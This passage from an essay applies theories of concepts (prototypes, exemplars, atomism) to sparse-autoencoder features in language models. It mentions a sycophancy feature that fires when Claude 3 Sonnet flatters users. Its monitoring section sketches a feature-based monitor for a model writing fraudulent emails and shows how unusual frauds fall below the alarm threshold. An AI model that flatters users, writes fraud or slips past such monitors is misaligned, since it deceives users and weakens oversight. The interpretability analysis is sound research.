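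Bloch-Mullins (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality*, argues that all these camps wrongly treat similarity and causal knowledge as separate parts. Fur is excellent evidence that an animal is a cat if the alternatives are birds, but useless if they are dogs, which also have fur. Murphy and Medin argued that something has to select the properties to compare. Bloch-Mullins holds that causal knowledge often does this, but that causal accounts also need similarity. On this view, a researcher who found a "prototype part" and a "theory part" in a network should expect neither to work properly alone.

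For networks, the dispute is partly about whether changing one piece of information changes the others. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers edited the weights of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The information was connected in only one direction, which fits neither a fully integrated concept nor completely separate stores.

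That experiment changed a single fact about a landmark. A closer test would change what a model has learned about how tomatoes grow, then check whether it still sorts them with the vegetables when it must answer in one word. Machery's description would fit better if the sorting never changed, and the hybrid view would fit better if it changed whenever the model could reason before answering.

### Features as representations

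One can also deny that a feature is any of the three. A bird feature might be the network's representation of birds, while prototypes, exemplars and theories describe the information associated with it. In the terms used for people, the feature would correspond to the concept and the information to the conception.

Fodor's atomism is the best-known version of this view for human concepts. Atomists hold that most simple concepts have no internal structure and get their content from their relation to the world. Stainton and Viger (2000) call atomism the most radical part of Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts*, and note how much of the book deals with the "doorknob/DOORKNOB" problem. If the concept of a doorknob has no parts, people can't build it out of simpler ideas, so it's puzzling that they acquire it from meeting doorknobs rather than giraffes. Fodor's answer is roughly that a doorknob just is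 the kind of thing that strikes minds like ours as a doorknob after we have met typical ones. On this account, prototypes help people acquire the concept but aren't part of it.

The division suits sparse autoencoders fairly well. A unit's input weights could resemble a prototype, while the direction it adds to the reconstruction just stands for birds. This would explain how a feature can respond more strongly to robins than to penguins even if later layers treat both simply as birds. But if those layers use the difference in strength, that difference is part of what the feature passes on and is harder to assign to the surrounding information.

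The view also assumes that the feature represents something. Chalmers points out that not every interpretable feature is a concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery or even having the concept. The feature might be more like a character trait. Other features might correspond to whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or to attitudes such as uncertainty.

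Researchers could test the sycophancy feature by having the model discuss a novel in which a courtier flatters a king. If the feature were active whenever the model discussed the courtier's flattery, even bluntly, it would plausibly be a concept of sycophancy. If it were active only when the model itself flattered the user, it would be better described as a trait, and asking whether it is a prototype would make little sense.

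### Labelling a feature

Suppose the 20 texts that most strongly activate a feature are all about garden songbirds. A researcher might label the feature "songbirds". If it works like a prototype of birds, that label is too narrow. Songbirds rank highest only because they are typical birds, and penguins should also activate the feature, but more weakly. If it works like a set of exemplars, penguins may produce a separate group of fairly strong activations outside the top 20. If it reflects causal knowledge about birds, it should respond to a robin that surgeons have made to look like a bat, but not to a toy robin.

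The theories help researchers choose which texts to test a feature on. Once a researcher has tried texts about penguins, bats, toy robins and altered robins, the results show how well each label fits, whichever theory is right. But testing more texts cannot settle whether a response to bats is a mistake, so people with different accounts of reference may label the same feature differently.

The check also depends on the judge. Chalmers finds it somewhat questionable to rely on Claude to interpret Claude's own features. If the judge and the model both fail to recognize the same unusual birds, a wrong label can pass the check.

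### Monitoring a model

Chalmers suggests running an autoencoder alongside a model and recording which features are active on each token. A company could use this log to catch a model writing fraudulent emails. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emails are fraudulent. Sixteen are ordinary phishing and activate a fraud feature above 6. The other four are unusual, such as a forged condolence letter that asks for a donation, and activate the feature at only 3 or 4.

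| Alarm level | Frauds caught | Honest emails flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 of 20 | 5 | 76% |
| 3 | 20 of 20 | 98 | 17% |

The theories suggest different remedies. A prototype-like feature would tend to respond weakly to unusual frauds, so the company would have to accept more false alarms or add another detector. If the feature is exemplar-like, training on one forged condolence letter should help it catch similar letters but not fake invoices. A feature that reflected the model's understanding of the deception should respond however the email was worded, and would fail mainly when the model had not identified the email as deceptive.

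If the company had a large and varied collection of unusual frauds, it could measure how many the monitor missed and choose the alarm level without a theory. The theory matters for frauds that nobody has collected yet. Even then, a missed case does not prove that the feature works as a prototype, because another feature may have absorbed the case, as a robin feature can absorb robins.

### Sharing a concept

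One language model could be trained only on texts from before 1750, when writers commonly classed whales as fish, and another on modern texts. If both had a feature that responds to fish, would they share the concept of fish?

A prototype theorist would probably say that the two models share the concept of fish, since a cod is a typical fish for both, but would have to decide how much the two summaries may differ. Exemplar theorists would find this harder to decide, because the models have read about different fish. A theory-theorist might say the concepts differ, because the modern model links fish to gills and ancestry in ways the older texts do not. Khalidi raises this difficulty for both prototypes and theories. If every change in belief changed the concept, two people could hardly ever share one, and one person could hardly keep the same concept after a biology lesson.

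Fodor finds that result unacceptable, because people must be able to share concepts to agree or disagree. An atomist could say that both models refer to fish and that the older one is wrong about whales. Someone who thinks the concepts differ might say instead that the older model is right about "fish" in its own sense, which covers whales.

An engineer moving a fish detector from one model to the other can ignore the dispute and need only check whether the matching feature in the second model picks out the same texts, including texts about whales. The dispute matters when someone says that two models disagree about a word such as "harm". If the models share the concept, at least one of their answers is wrong, but if their concepts differ, both answers may be right about different things, and giving the models more facts may not make their answers agree.

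### Possessing a concept

A network that only sorts photographs might recognise birds in 99 pictures out of 100 but be unable to do anything else with the category. A prototype theorist could credit it with the concept if it compared each picture with a summary. An exemplar theorist would ask whether it had stored examples. A theory-theorist would say it lacks the concept because it does not represent why birds have wings. Lopes would also ask whether it can represent that this is the same bird as before, or that all birds have feathers.

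Khalidi describes a range of views on what a thinker needs in order to have concepts. Minimalists require only the ability to tell things apart and some ability to combine concepts, so infants and animals can qualify. Intellectualists also require language. Even a minimalist might reject the photograph sorter, because it can't combine "bird" with anything. A language model meets more of these conditions, but not necessarily because it has a bird feature.

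The London boroughs illustrate why a model's features aren't enough to show which concepts it has. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked, but Chalmers reports that just over half of the 32 had features of their own in the largest autoencoder for the model. If having a concept required having a feature, the model would lack concepts of places it could name. More plausibly, the model represented those boroughs in some other way, or the autoencoder was too small to separate them.

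So counting a model's concepts by counting an autoencoder's features can miss concepts that have no feature of their own and include features, like the one for sycophancy, that may not be concepts. This doesn't matter for predicting whether the model can tell someone which borough Wembley is in, which is easier to find out by asking it.
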